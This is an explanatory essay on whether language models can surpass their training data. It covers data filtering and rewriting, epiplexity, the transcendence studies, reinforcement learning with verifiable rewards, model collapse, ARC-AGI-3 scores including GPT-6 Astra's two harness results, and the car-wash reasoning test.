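Models trained only on rewritten text usually did worse than those that also saw the original pages. For tutorials, the average score fell from 14.30 to 12.32. The drop was mainly in everyday language and common sense, which the web covers in many different ways. This effect is similar to model collapse but milder. In model collapse, models trained on other models' output gradually lose the rarer parts of human writing.

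The rewritten formats also resemble the tests, which mostly consist of questions and answers. Compared with DataComp-LM's text, the table format raised the score on a reading test by 18.72 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, which tests predicting how everyday situations continue, from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues caution that some of the improvement may come from matching the tests' format, so the averages probably overstate how much better the data is in general.

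### Junk text and larger models

Filtering does little harm when a developer has more text than the model can use. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) studied the opposite case, in which text is scarce and computation is plentiful. It compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of that sample. The goal was to find the lowest next-token penalty that any combination of model size and training time could achieve on each dataset. DataComp-LM's filter left only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, so a model had to train on the same text many times.

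The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little computation but the best with enough. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the full sample than on any filtered version, while a model with 15 million parameters still did better with most of the filters after 100 billion tokens of training. The best dataset therefore depended on the model, which makes it hard to rank data and model size as separate bottlenecks.

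Mohri and colleagues then added two kinds of junk to the sample. The first was random strings of letters, and large models trained with these did nearly as well as models trained on the sample alone. The second was extra web pages with their words in random order. Adding up to four times as much shuffled text as ordinary text may even improve a model with 330 million parameters. After about 11 billion tokens of training, models trained with shuffled text overtook the model trained on the sample alone, except when the shuffled dataset was the largest, at eight times the size of the sample. A shuffled version of "The capital of France is Paris" still places France near Paris, so a model can learn that they are connected. A large model may also have enough capacity to learn that some pages are gibberish without its predictions about normal pages getting worse. *Do we really have to filter out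 random noise in pre-training data* (2025) similarly reports that 5% random noise raised the penalty by only 0.2%.

These results seem to conflict with those of Subramanyam and colleagues, whose model learned almost nothing from noisy samples. But they used one small network and trained it on each dataset only once, while the benefits that Mohri and colleagues found needed larger networks and many repetitions. Subramanyam's noisy samples were also harder to recognise as noise, because half the tokens in each were still in place.

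False statements should do more harm than gibberish. Mohri and colleagues expect that any model would learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if enough pages stated it. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions and had a language model judge whether a selection of them supported or contradicted the correct answers. For astronomy, an average of about two pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it, while most pages did neither. They conclude that actively misleading text is fairly rare, though they checked only a few subjects.

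Junk can also harm a model that has already been trained. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained four finished models further on posts from Twitter/X. The junk was short posts with more than 500 likes, replies and shares, and the control was long posts with none. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens, which is tiny compared with pretraining data. They then gave every model the same brief training in following instructions.

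Before this experiment, Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 77.2% on a harder set of school science questions when it wrote out its reasoning. It scored 72.1% after training on the control posts and 57.2% after training on the junk. When it answered without writing out its reasoning, the gap was much smaller, with scores of 46.2% after the control posts and 41.6% after the junk. The models mostly failed by skipping steps or cutting their reasoning short. They may have learned to write briefly from the short posts rather than lost the ability to reason. But further training on instructions and clean text only partly repaired the damage, which suggests the change was more than a superficial habit.

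Xing and colleagues also tried selecting junk by its content, such as clickbait and exaggerated claims. Training only on this junk lowered the reasoning score to 67.7%, compared with 76.6% for training on the better posts. When a fifth of the posts were better ones, the score was 77.6%, so the harm had disappeared. Mohri and colleagues always kept some ordinary text in the mixture, which may be one reason their models still performed so well.

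### Cheaper abilities and new ones

In many of these cases, better data let a model reach the same ability with less computation. The French model trained on filtered text needed 40,000 steps to reach the score that the model trained on unfiltered text reached in 200,000. This fivefold reduction can determine what a developer with a fixed budget can build. But it supports a weaker claim about data than Betker's, because more computation could have produced the same score from the unfiltered text.

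None of the filtering or rewriting experiments shows that better text gave a language model a kind of ability it could not have gained from more training on ordinary web text. Most could not have detected such an ability, because they compared the average scores of small models after a short, fixed period of training. A better test would train one model on each dataset until neither improved, then look for tasks that only one could do. Mohri and colleagues came close to training for that long, and the advantage of filtering disappeared. However, they judged the models mainly by the next-token penalty, which can hide differences in reasoning.

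The clearest differences in ability come from the laboratory experiments with street maps and logic puzzles, in which the better data contained information that the other data lacked or made very hard to extract. Filtering only removes text, so it can't add such information, but rewriting can, since a worked solution may include steps missing from the original page. The success of the mathematical format fits this explanation, but an average over 12 tests can't show whether the models learned a new method.

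### How much text is left

Improving models with more human writing will eventually reach a limit. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate by Villalobos and others that the internet holds between 200 and 500 trillion tokens of text. They say the largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, and cite a forecast that runs will use 10^29 by 2030.

A training run takes about six operations per parameter per token, and a common rule recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations would use about 41 trillion tokens, and a run of 10^29 would use about 580 trillion, which is more than the whole estimated stock. On these assumptions, the largest runs would use up the internet's text by about 2030. The shortage would come sooner if developers trained smaller models on more text than the rule recommends, as they often do because smaller models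 are cheaper to run afterwards. It would come later if computing power grew more slowly than forecast.

Developers who filter strictly reach the data limit much sooner. DataComp-LM's selection contains about 3.8 trillion tokens, but under the same rule a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion. Repeating text can make up some of the difference. Mohri and colleagues cite a finding by Muennighoff and others that returns diminish after about four passes through the same data. Four passes through DataComp-LM's selection would provide about 15 trillion tokens, which is still too few. With four passes, though, the 580-trillion-token run would need only about 145 trillion distinct tokens, which is within the estimated stock if the developer doesn't filter heavily.

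Repeating training data too many times can make a model worse. In some of Mohri and colleagues' runs with more than 100 passes, the loss on unseen text began to rise again. Seto and colleagues saw a milder effect. When they kept only the best 5% of their French text, they had to repeat it so often that the model scored about 1 percentage point lower than when they kept the best 10%.

Poorer text may therefore become worth keeping as computation grows. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments with a billion-parameter model, the unfiltered data gave better results than a moderately filtered version after about one pass when the sample had 670 million tokens, and after about ten when it had 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. From these trends, the researchers predict that all 240 trillion tokens in DataComp-LM's collection would become better than the filtered version at around 10^30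 operations, or 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current runs. The prediction is very uncertain because that dataset is 24,000 times larger than any they tested. Developers have good reason to filter until they have that much computation.

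## Whether a learner can surpass its training data

When human writing runs short, developers can have models write more text or learn from the results of their own attempts. Many people doubt that either method can raise a model above the level of its original data. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, seems to prove them right. Let W be something a learner wants to know about, X the available data about it, and Y anything the learner then computes from X. The theorem states that

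I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If a photograph is too blurred to show whether a number plate ends in 3 or 8, sharpening it on a computer can't reveal the answer. A similar rule applies to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A short program can't produce anything much more complex than the program and its input combined.

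### Structure that computing can create

AlphaZero, a game-playing system that DeepMind introduced in 2017, seems to break this rule. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning algorithm fit into a short program that uses no human games. Yet running the program produces a network that plays at a superhuman level and stores megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that, by the classical measures, this network contains almost no information beyond the short program.

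They answer that the classical measures assume unlimited computing power. With enough of it, anyone could work out perfect play from the rules, and the trained network would add nothing. Similarly, a sudoku puzzle determines its solution, but someone with only a minute to solve it still learns something from seeing the solution.

Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to a time limit T. Among all programs P that run within the limit, they take the one, P*, that minimises

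|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data X using the program's predictions, which is small if the program predicts well. A longer program is worthwhile only if it reduces the second term by more than it increases the first. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, or the amount of structure a learner with that much time can extract. The second term for P* measures what still looks random. A list of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity because no program predicts it better than a trivial one. A word repeated a million times also has almost none, because a very short program predicts it perfectly.

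Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a network:

epiplexity ≈ Σ (loss on each batch when the network first meets it − loss of the finished network on that batch)

This is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. Suppose a network reads four batches of a million tokens each, with losses of 5, 4, 3.5 and 3 bits per token, and the finished network's loss is 3. The area is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 3.5 million bits. If the tokens were random, the loss would stay at 5 and the area would be zero. If they followed a simple repeating pattern, the loss might fall to zero within a thousand tokens, and the area would be at most 5,000 bits.

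This estimate isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result may not be a bound, and the program it implies may not run within the time limit. Finzi and colleagues also give a stricter method that usually ranks datasets similarly but takes two to ten times as long.

They tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. A network had to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. It learned the periodic patterns of one rule almost immediately and made no progress on another, whose output looked random. On a third, its loss kept falling slowly as it learned more of the structure. The programs for the three rules are almost identical, so the amount to be learned came from running them, not from their length.

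A predictor may even need methods that the source of the data never used. A novelist can choose the murderer first and add the clues afterwards, but a reader predicting the name has to reason from the clues. In a simple version of this, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of next-symbol probabilities and showed a network only part of the table before each sequence. To predict well, the network had to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence, something the generating program never did. The network's final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that uses both the visible part of the table and these estimates.

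The data processing inequality still holds, but it limits a learner less than it seems to. Computation can reveal consequences of the data that would otherwise take too long to find, though it can't supply facts that the data doesn't determine.

### Whether more structure means better transfer

Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any given new task, because a network may extract a lot of structure that the task doesn't need. In one experiment, they trained networks on the same chess games in two formats. One format listed the moves and then the final board. The other listed the board first, which made the moves harder to predict and raised the epiplexity. After further training, the two networks solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the one that had seen the board first was much better at judging which side was ahead.

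In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) used the measure to choose training data. Their method predicts during training which parts of a text collection would add the most epiplexity, then draws more text from those parts. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way averaged 43.3% on ten language tests, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier method and 42.2% with no selection. At 124 million parameters, the new method led the earlier one by only 0.1 points. The researchers also trained separate models on five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and test scores, but five cases are too few to establish a general rule.

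### Imitating many people at once

A model that imitates many people can outperform each of them by averaging out their mistakes. Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that a majority is right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

So the group is right 78.4% of the time, and a group of eleven such advisers would be right about 92% of the time.

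This advantage depends on the advisers making independent errors. If they all learned from the same textbook and always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. If they instead share a misconception on a fifth of the questions and err independently on the rest, each could still be right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of three would be right 76.6% of the time. Adding more advisers with the same misconception could never raise this above 80%.

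A language model can take a similar vote when it writes. If 70% of the people who answer a question in its training data get it right, a well-trained model gives the right answer a probability of about 70%. A setting called temperature controls how often the model chooses its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, it chooses each answer as often as its probability indicates, so it is wrong about 30% of the time. Near 0, it almost always chooses the most likely answer, which here is the right one. Similarly, some deaf children sign more consistently than the parents they learned from.

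Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that if every expert is equally likely to answer each question, a model that gives each answer as often as the experts do scores no better than the best expert, because its score is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature can remove this limit.

They then trained transformers with 50 million parameters on records of online chess games, without including the rules or the players' ratings. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1,300. At a temperature close to 0, both played at a rating of around 1,500. A player who leads by 450 rating points scores more than nine points out of ten on average, so the improvement over 1,000-rated players was large. Most of it came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly removed occasional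 blunders.

A network trained on the games of players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in these games were less varied than in weaker players' games, and suggest that stronger players' errors cancel out less. A weak player may play like a stronger one who makes random mistakes, but a 1,500-rated player's mistakes are more often shared by others at that level. The researchers say their results provide no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

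*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, studied other ways a model can surpass a group of teachers. The researchers invented people and places and had simulated experts write about them. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Most experts were wrong about any given fact, but their wrong answers were scattered among many alternatives, so the right answer was usually the most common one.

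A model can learn the truth despite shared misconceptions if people write mainly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues gave each expert accurate knowledge of only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain areas, and made experts more likely to write about those areas. With enough experts, the model was almost perfect. This requires that people who are more reliable on a topic also tend to write more about it. Lawyers usually write more about law than other people do, but on some subjects the misinformed may write the most.

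Combining facts from different experts was much harder for a model. One expert might know that Ana's teacher is Ben, and another that Ben comes from Lund, but neither would know where Ana's teacher comes from. A model with 1 billion parameters learned nearly all the separate facts but answered only 34% of such combined questions, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. More varied wording raised its score to 37%, and writing out the intermediate fact raised it to over 60%. Combining knowledge can yield conclusions that none of the sources had reached, but Abreu and colleagues say their account doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

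### Learning from results

A learner can do better than its teachers' answers if it can find out which of its own attempts succeed. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games by playing against itself, a method called self-play, and AlphaZero extended this to chess and shogi. For each position, the network suggests promising moves and a search program explores what might follow. Training then adjusts the network towards the moves the search favoured and towards predicting who won. The network can keep improving this way because the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guesses.

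This history shows that a learning system can surpass human examples. But the programs could simulate millions of games using exact rules, and each game had a clear winner. Most human tasks have no perfect simulator. Transformer also notes that AlphaZero's chess skills wouldn't transfer to Othello or protein folding, although its learning method might.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards brings part of this method to language models, with an automatic check in place of a winner. Its critics think it only makes the model use what it learned in pretraining more reliably. They test this by giving the pretrained model, called the base model, many attempts at each problem. The pass@k score is the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its expected score on that problem is

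pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 2%, the model will probably fail on one attempt, but it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 128. A model can therefore improve at pass@1 while getting worse at pass@256, as in this invented example with two problems:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
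| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

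A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. The base model also assigned a reasonable probability to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had introduced no fundamentally new reasoning. But training a model on solutions written by a stronger model did expand the range of problems it could solve. This supports the data claim, since the new abilities came with new text.

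But an ability that appears once in 256 attempts is of little use unless something can identify the successful one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain a correct solution, though not within a realistic number of attempts. A student who goes from solving a problem once in a hundred tries to solving it every time has learned something, even if every step was already familiar.

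### The replies from 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 score can hide new abilities. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is another name for the same method.) Developers typically give the model eight attempts at each training problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)^256, or about one in 700 trillion. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256 score, but it makes the model favour a few familiar solutions and lose others.

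Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average pass@1 score on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 score fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more problems became unsolvable. When the researchers trained the model only on problems that it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 score on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

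The last result is the most important, because it shows that reinforcement learning does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. The newly solvable problems are weaker evidence of a new ability, because a base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts still has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The base model may therefore already have been able to solve some of these problems.

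Standard methods learn little from problems that the model never solves, because they have no successful attempt to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, or planned order of training problems, can overcome this. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) focuses more on the loss of rare correct solutions. It recommends separate goals for preserving these solutions, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones. The paper's evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics tests.

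Making familiar steps more reliable can also let a model solve new problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 100-step chain about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy per step to 99%, it will succeed 37% of the time. No single step is new, but the model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach. Further training can then reinforce solutions that the base model would almost never have produced.

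Researchers have also looked for changes inside the networks. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in reinforcement learning but had one by the end, and interprets them as new reasoning behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) instead finds that training changed which answers a model gave without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors. These findings are compatible, because training can add some features while leaving others unchanged.

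According to a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the effect of reinforcement learning depends largely on how close a task is to the limit of what the base model can do. It mostly makes the model more consistent at tasks it can already manage, but may produce new behaviour near the limit. This view fits the experiments better than either extreme. Yue and colleagues have good evidence that the methods they tested mainly strengthened existing abilities, but they haven't shown that every form of reinforcement learning must do the same. Their models were also small, so the experiments are weak evidence about the systems that produced the mathematical results of 2026.

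### Model collapse and outside checks

Models that train on their own output without any check on quality risk model collapse. Suppose one sentence in a thousand in human writing uses a certain rare expression. A perfect imitator writes 1,000 sentences, and a second model learns only from those. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the expression, in which case the second model can't learn it. Repeating the process permanently removes more and more rare expressions, facts and styles. Lowering the temperature speeds up the loss, because favoring the most common answers removes correct but unusual answers along with the mistakes.

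Su and colleagues saw both the harm and a possible benefit when they trained GPT-2 further on text from a second copy of GPT-2. The first model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 24.7 to 26.6 on real web text. When they also trained the second copy to write text with high epiplexity, the first model's perplexity rose to 27.4. Yet after fine-tuning on seven language tasks, the model trained on high-epiplexity text had an average score of 76.7, compared with 73.9 for the original GPT-2.

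Most of that gain, about 2.2 of the 2.8 points, came from a single task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, and the original model's score on that task varied widely between runs. Text from the copy without the extra training also raised the average, to 76.0. Mixtures of real and synthetic text did better than either alone. When the researchers started from random weights instead of GPT-2's, the synthetic text brought no improvement, so the useful structure apparently came from earlier training on human writing.

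When Su and colleagues rewarded the copy for writing text that was easy to predict, 47% of its short phrases were repeats, compared with 3% in real text. When they rewarded it only for how much the first model learned from the latest batch, the text drifted towards noise. Both rewards came from the models' own predictions, and nothing outside the models tested whether the text was true or useful.

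An outside check can prevent a model from learning its own mistakes. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems and gets 100 right. Training on every attempt would teach it mostly wrong answers. If a perfect checker rejects the failures, the model has 100 correct solutions to learn from, including some to problems it rarely solves. If the checker instead accepts 5% of the wrong answers, the training set also includes 45 wrong solutions, which make up 31% of it. The checker has to be more accurate on harder problems, because more of the model's attempts are wrong.

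Fields differ greatly in the checks that people can build. A proof checker or a set of tests for a program adds no information in the classical sense, because the problem already determines which answers are right, but it saves a huge amount of searching. An experiment can also reveal facts that were not in the training data. Successful synthetic data doesn't contradict model collapse, because programs, proofs and games supply reliable checks in large numbers, and rewritten web pages keep much of the information that people put into the originals. Essays on history or business strategy offer much weaker checks, and models may drift there without anyone noticing.

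### Learning after release

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that imitation can't produce continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills from experience, as a person does over years in a job. Imitating an expert gives a model some of what the expert knows at the time, but not the process by which the expert improves.

Suppose a developer recorded every game AlphaZero played during training, starting with its first random moves, and trained a second network to predict the moves. With its weights frozen, the second network might copy AlphaZero's play at any stage in the record. To continue beyond the record, it would have to work out what AlphaZero would have learned from millions more games, which would mean carrying out AlphaZero's training within its own calculations. In Byrnes's view, the only practical way to get the results of a long learning process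 is to run it and let the weights change.

One reply is that models with frozen weights already learn from what they read. In the experiment with eight symbols, the network estimated the missing probabilities separately for each sequence, so training on prediction had given it a small learning procedure. A language model can similarly pick up an invented word or an unfamiliar file format from a few examples in a conversation. This refutes the strongest version of the claim, that imitation can't teach any way of learning. But a model retains what it learns this way only while the text is in its context, and estimating a few probabilities is far simpler than mastering a new science. A model could keep notes, but it would still have to reread them, whereas a person can eventually work without notes after enough practice.

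The other reply is that developers can keep changing the weights. They already do this during reinforcement learning, but stop before release. Byrnes's argument is about imitation with frozen weights, so it doesn't rule this out, though he doubts that present training methods could become real continual learning. Developers stop partly for convenience, since a company that let each customer's copy learn separately would have to maintain and test many different models.

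There are also technical obstacles. A person may need five corrections to change a habit, and a system that needed 500 would be frustrating to work with. New training can also damage old abilities, as it did in the models that lost some of their reasoning ability after brief training on popular social media posts. And a system that learned from all its work would need a way to tell its successes from its failures. Programmers can often provide this with automatic tests, but a manager may not find out for years whether a decision was right.

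## What frontier models show on new problems

Most of the evidence so far comes from small networks trained on data that researchers chose. Released models are far more capable, but because their training data is secret, outsiders can rarely tell whether a problem is new to a model. Keeping test questions private doesn't fully solve this. A developer can have a model invent puzzles that resemble a test's public questions, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, perhaps millions of times. If the private questions resemble the public ones, the model will have practised almost everything in the private test.

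The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that something like this happened to the first two versions of Chollet's puzzle test, whether or not developers intended it. Both versions use coloured grids, which a model receives as numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. These are the test's colour codes, but the prompt included neither the codes nor the test's name.

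### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small video games. It measures how many moves a player needs to master an unfamiliar game, in keeping with Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the moves do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 private, and the designers deliberately gave the private games different mechanics.

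Each level has its own score:

level score = (baseline player's moves / model's moves)²

A model that takes 20 moves where the baseline player takes 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game contributes a fifteenth of the total. A model that matched the baseline on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score about 7%. When the test came out in March 2026, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

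The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it included a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished it, and the designers dropped or revised games that were too hard. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the figures for the public games add up to 145 wins in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, while only two of 14 finished another. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among players who completed it, so it leaves out people who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A model that scores 100% therefore does much better than a typical person.

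### Astra's two scores

The next models did no better at first, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of their play and found three common kinds of failure. In one, called "true local effect, false world model", a model correctly identified what a move did but fitted it into a wrong theory of the game.

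OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, and in September 2026 its successor, GPT-6 Astra, reached 62.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that shows the model each new frame, passes on its moves and determines what it can see of its earlier work.

The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. A model can carry forward notes it writes, but it loses its private reasoning between moves. When OpenAI investigated Sol's low score in July, it found that Sol had to work out the game again at every move. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the developer's own memory features to keep the private reasoning from move to move and condense the history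 when it grows too long.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which changes both the model and the harness. But its headline overstates the harness's role. OpenAI raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by turning on the same two memory features. If Sol could also score 38.3% on the private games, which are harder, the better harness would add about 31 percentage points to Sol's score and 37 to Astra's. Replacing Sol with Astra would add more, about 55 points with the Standard harness and 62 with the better one.

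The adapter also makes the comparison with people fairer in one respect, since a human player doesn't forget her reasoning after every move. It differs from a harness that supplies a strategy, such as the one researchers at Duke University built while looking at three of the public games. That harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of another game from 0% to 97.1%, but the score on a different game stayed at 0%. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers warned that Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation. For ARC-AGI-3, the features that ARC Prize describes are general memory aids with no advice about the games.

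Astra's notes in the Standard harness suggest how it played. It invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, load and direction. Astra relied on these notes to remember the game, so they must have affected its play, even though a written explanation need not match the process that produced an answer.

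ARC Prize calls Astra a step change in what frontier models can do. Its staff had expected even a model that could finish the games to need many more moves than people. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so they leave out much of the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

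The result also depends on which resource one counts. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Counting moves also leaves out what a player learned beforehand, which for Astra includes an unknown amount of training. OpenAI could have trained a model on similar games in the roughly five months after the test's release. ARC Prize reports no sign that it did, but nobody can rule this out without seeing the training data. Even with such training, Astra would still have had to learn the private games' own mechanics. In that case, a sceptic could attribute its success to dense practice, and a supporter of the data claim could reply that the right practice had taught it how to learn a new game.

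### Open problems and research

If nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't be in the training data. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved several longstanding open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. This conjecture concerns networks of points joined by lines, in which removing any one line never splits the network apart. The conjecture is that every such network has a collection of closed loops in which each line belongs to exactly two loops. The outlines of a cube's six faces are one such collection, because each edge borders two faces.

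OpenAI mentions this result only in passing, in an article about harness settings. Mathematicians can check each step of a proof, so readers don't have to take the company's word that it is correct. But a correct proof doesn't show how many attempts failed or how much people helped. Developers also tend to announce successes, and a single success doesn't show how often a model would succeed on other problems. A better measure would be the share of open problems a model solves from a list fixed in advance, with a set budget for each problem.

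A new proof may also combine familiar techniques, as most human proofs do. Such a proof refutes the claim that these models can only repeat what they have read, but not Yuan Cao's narrower claim that they can't invent truly new concepts. Cao's claim is hard to test for any system because, as Transformer points out about the neurosymbolic alternative, it is hard to prove that a concept lies completely beyond what a system learned in training.

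The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that a reasoning model can automate work in a field if the underlying language model contains enough knowledge of the field and the field gives exact feedback on what is correct. It cites an automated system that found a new result in quantum physics in late 2025. Proofs allow such feedback, but much research doesn't, because a scientist also has to decide which question is worth asking and whether a surprising result means anything. Astra's performance on games that signal every completed level provides little evidence about research that requires these judgments.

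### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly every time.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that even "drive" may be right for the wrong reason. A model may have noticed that the car has to be there, or it may simply favour driving. To find out, one can ask the same question about someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The difference between the two answers measures whether the model responds to the hidden requirement:

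S = P(drive, if the car needs washing) − P(drive, if it doesn't)

A model that always says "drive" gets full marks on the original question but has an S of 0. A model that responds perfectly to the requirement has an S of 1.

They first tested seven models with published weights, varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Each model's preference for walking fell as the distance grew, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, whereas distance would make no difference to a model that applied the rule that the car must be there. The need to bring the car only shifted this preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six models therefore still recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh answered correctly at every distance, but mainly because its preference for walking was weak for any trip, even to a coffee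 shop 10 metres away.

This looks like a statistical shortcut. The models seem to weigh the requirement against the distance, when the requirement alone should settle the question. But the result covers only their answers, and nobody has traced the internal calculation that produces them.

Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small change, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, removes the requirement and reverses the right answer. They put them to ten models, including these five:

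| | Respects the requirement when it applies | Acts as if it applies when it doesn't | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The human score is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which at least four of five raters agreed. Even so, the best models came close to it or slightly exceeded it. Their most common error was to follow a requirement that didn't apply, which is the reverse of the car-wash mistake.

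Questions like the original one, where an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. The ten models' answers accounted for the requirement 73% of the time on these questions, compared with at least 92% on every other type. GPT-5.4's rate was only 47%. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a requirement, although the fame of the car-wash question may have helped some models.

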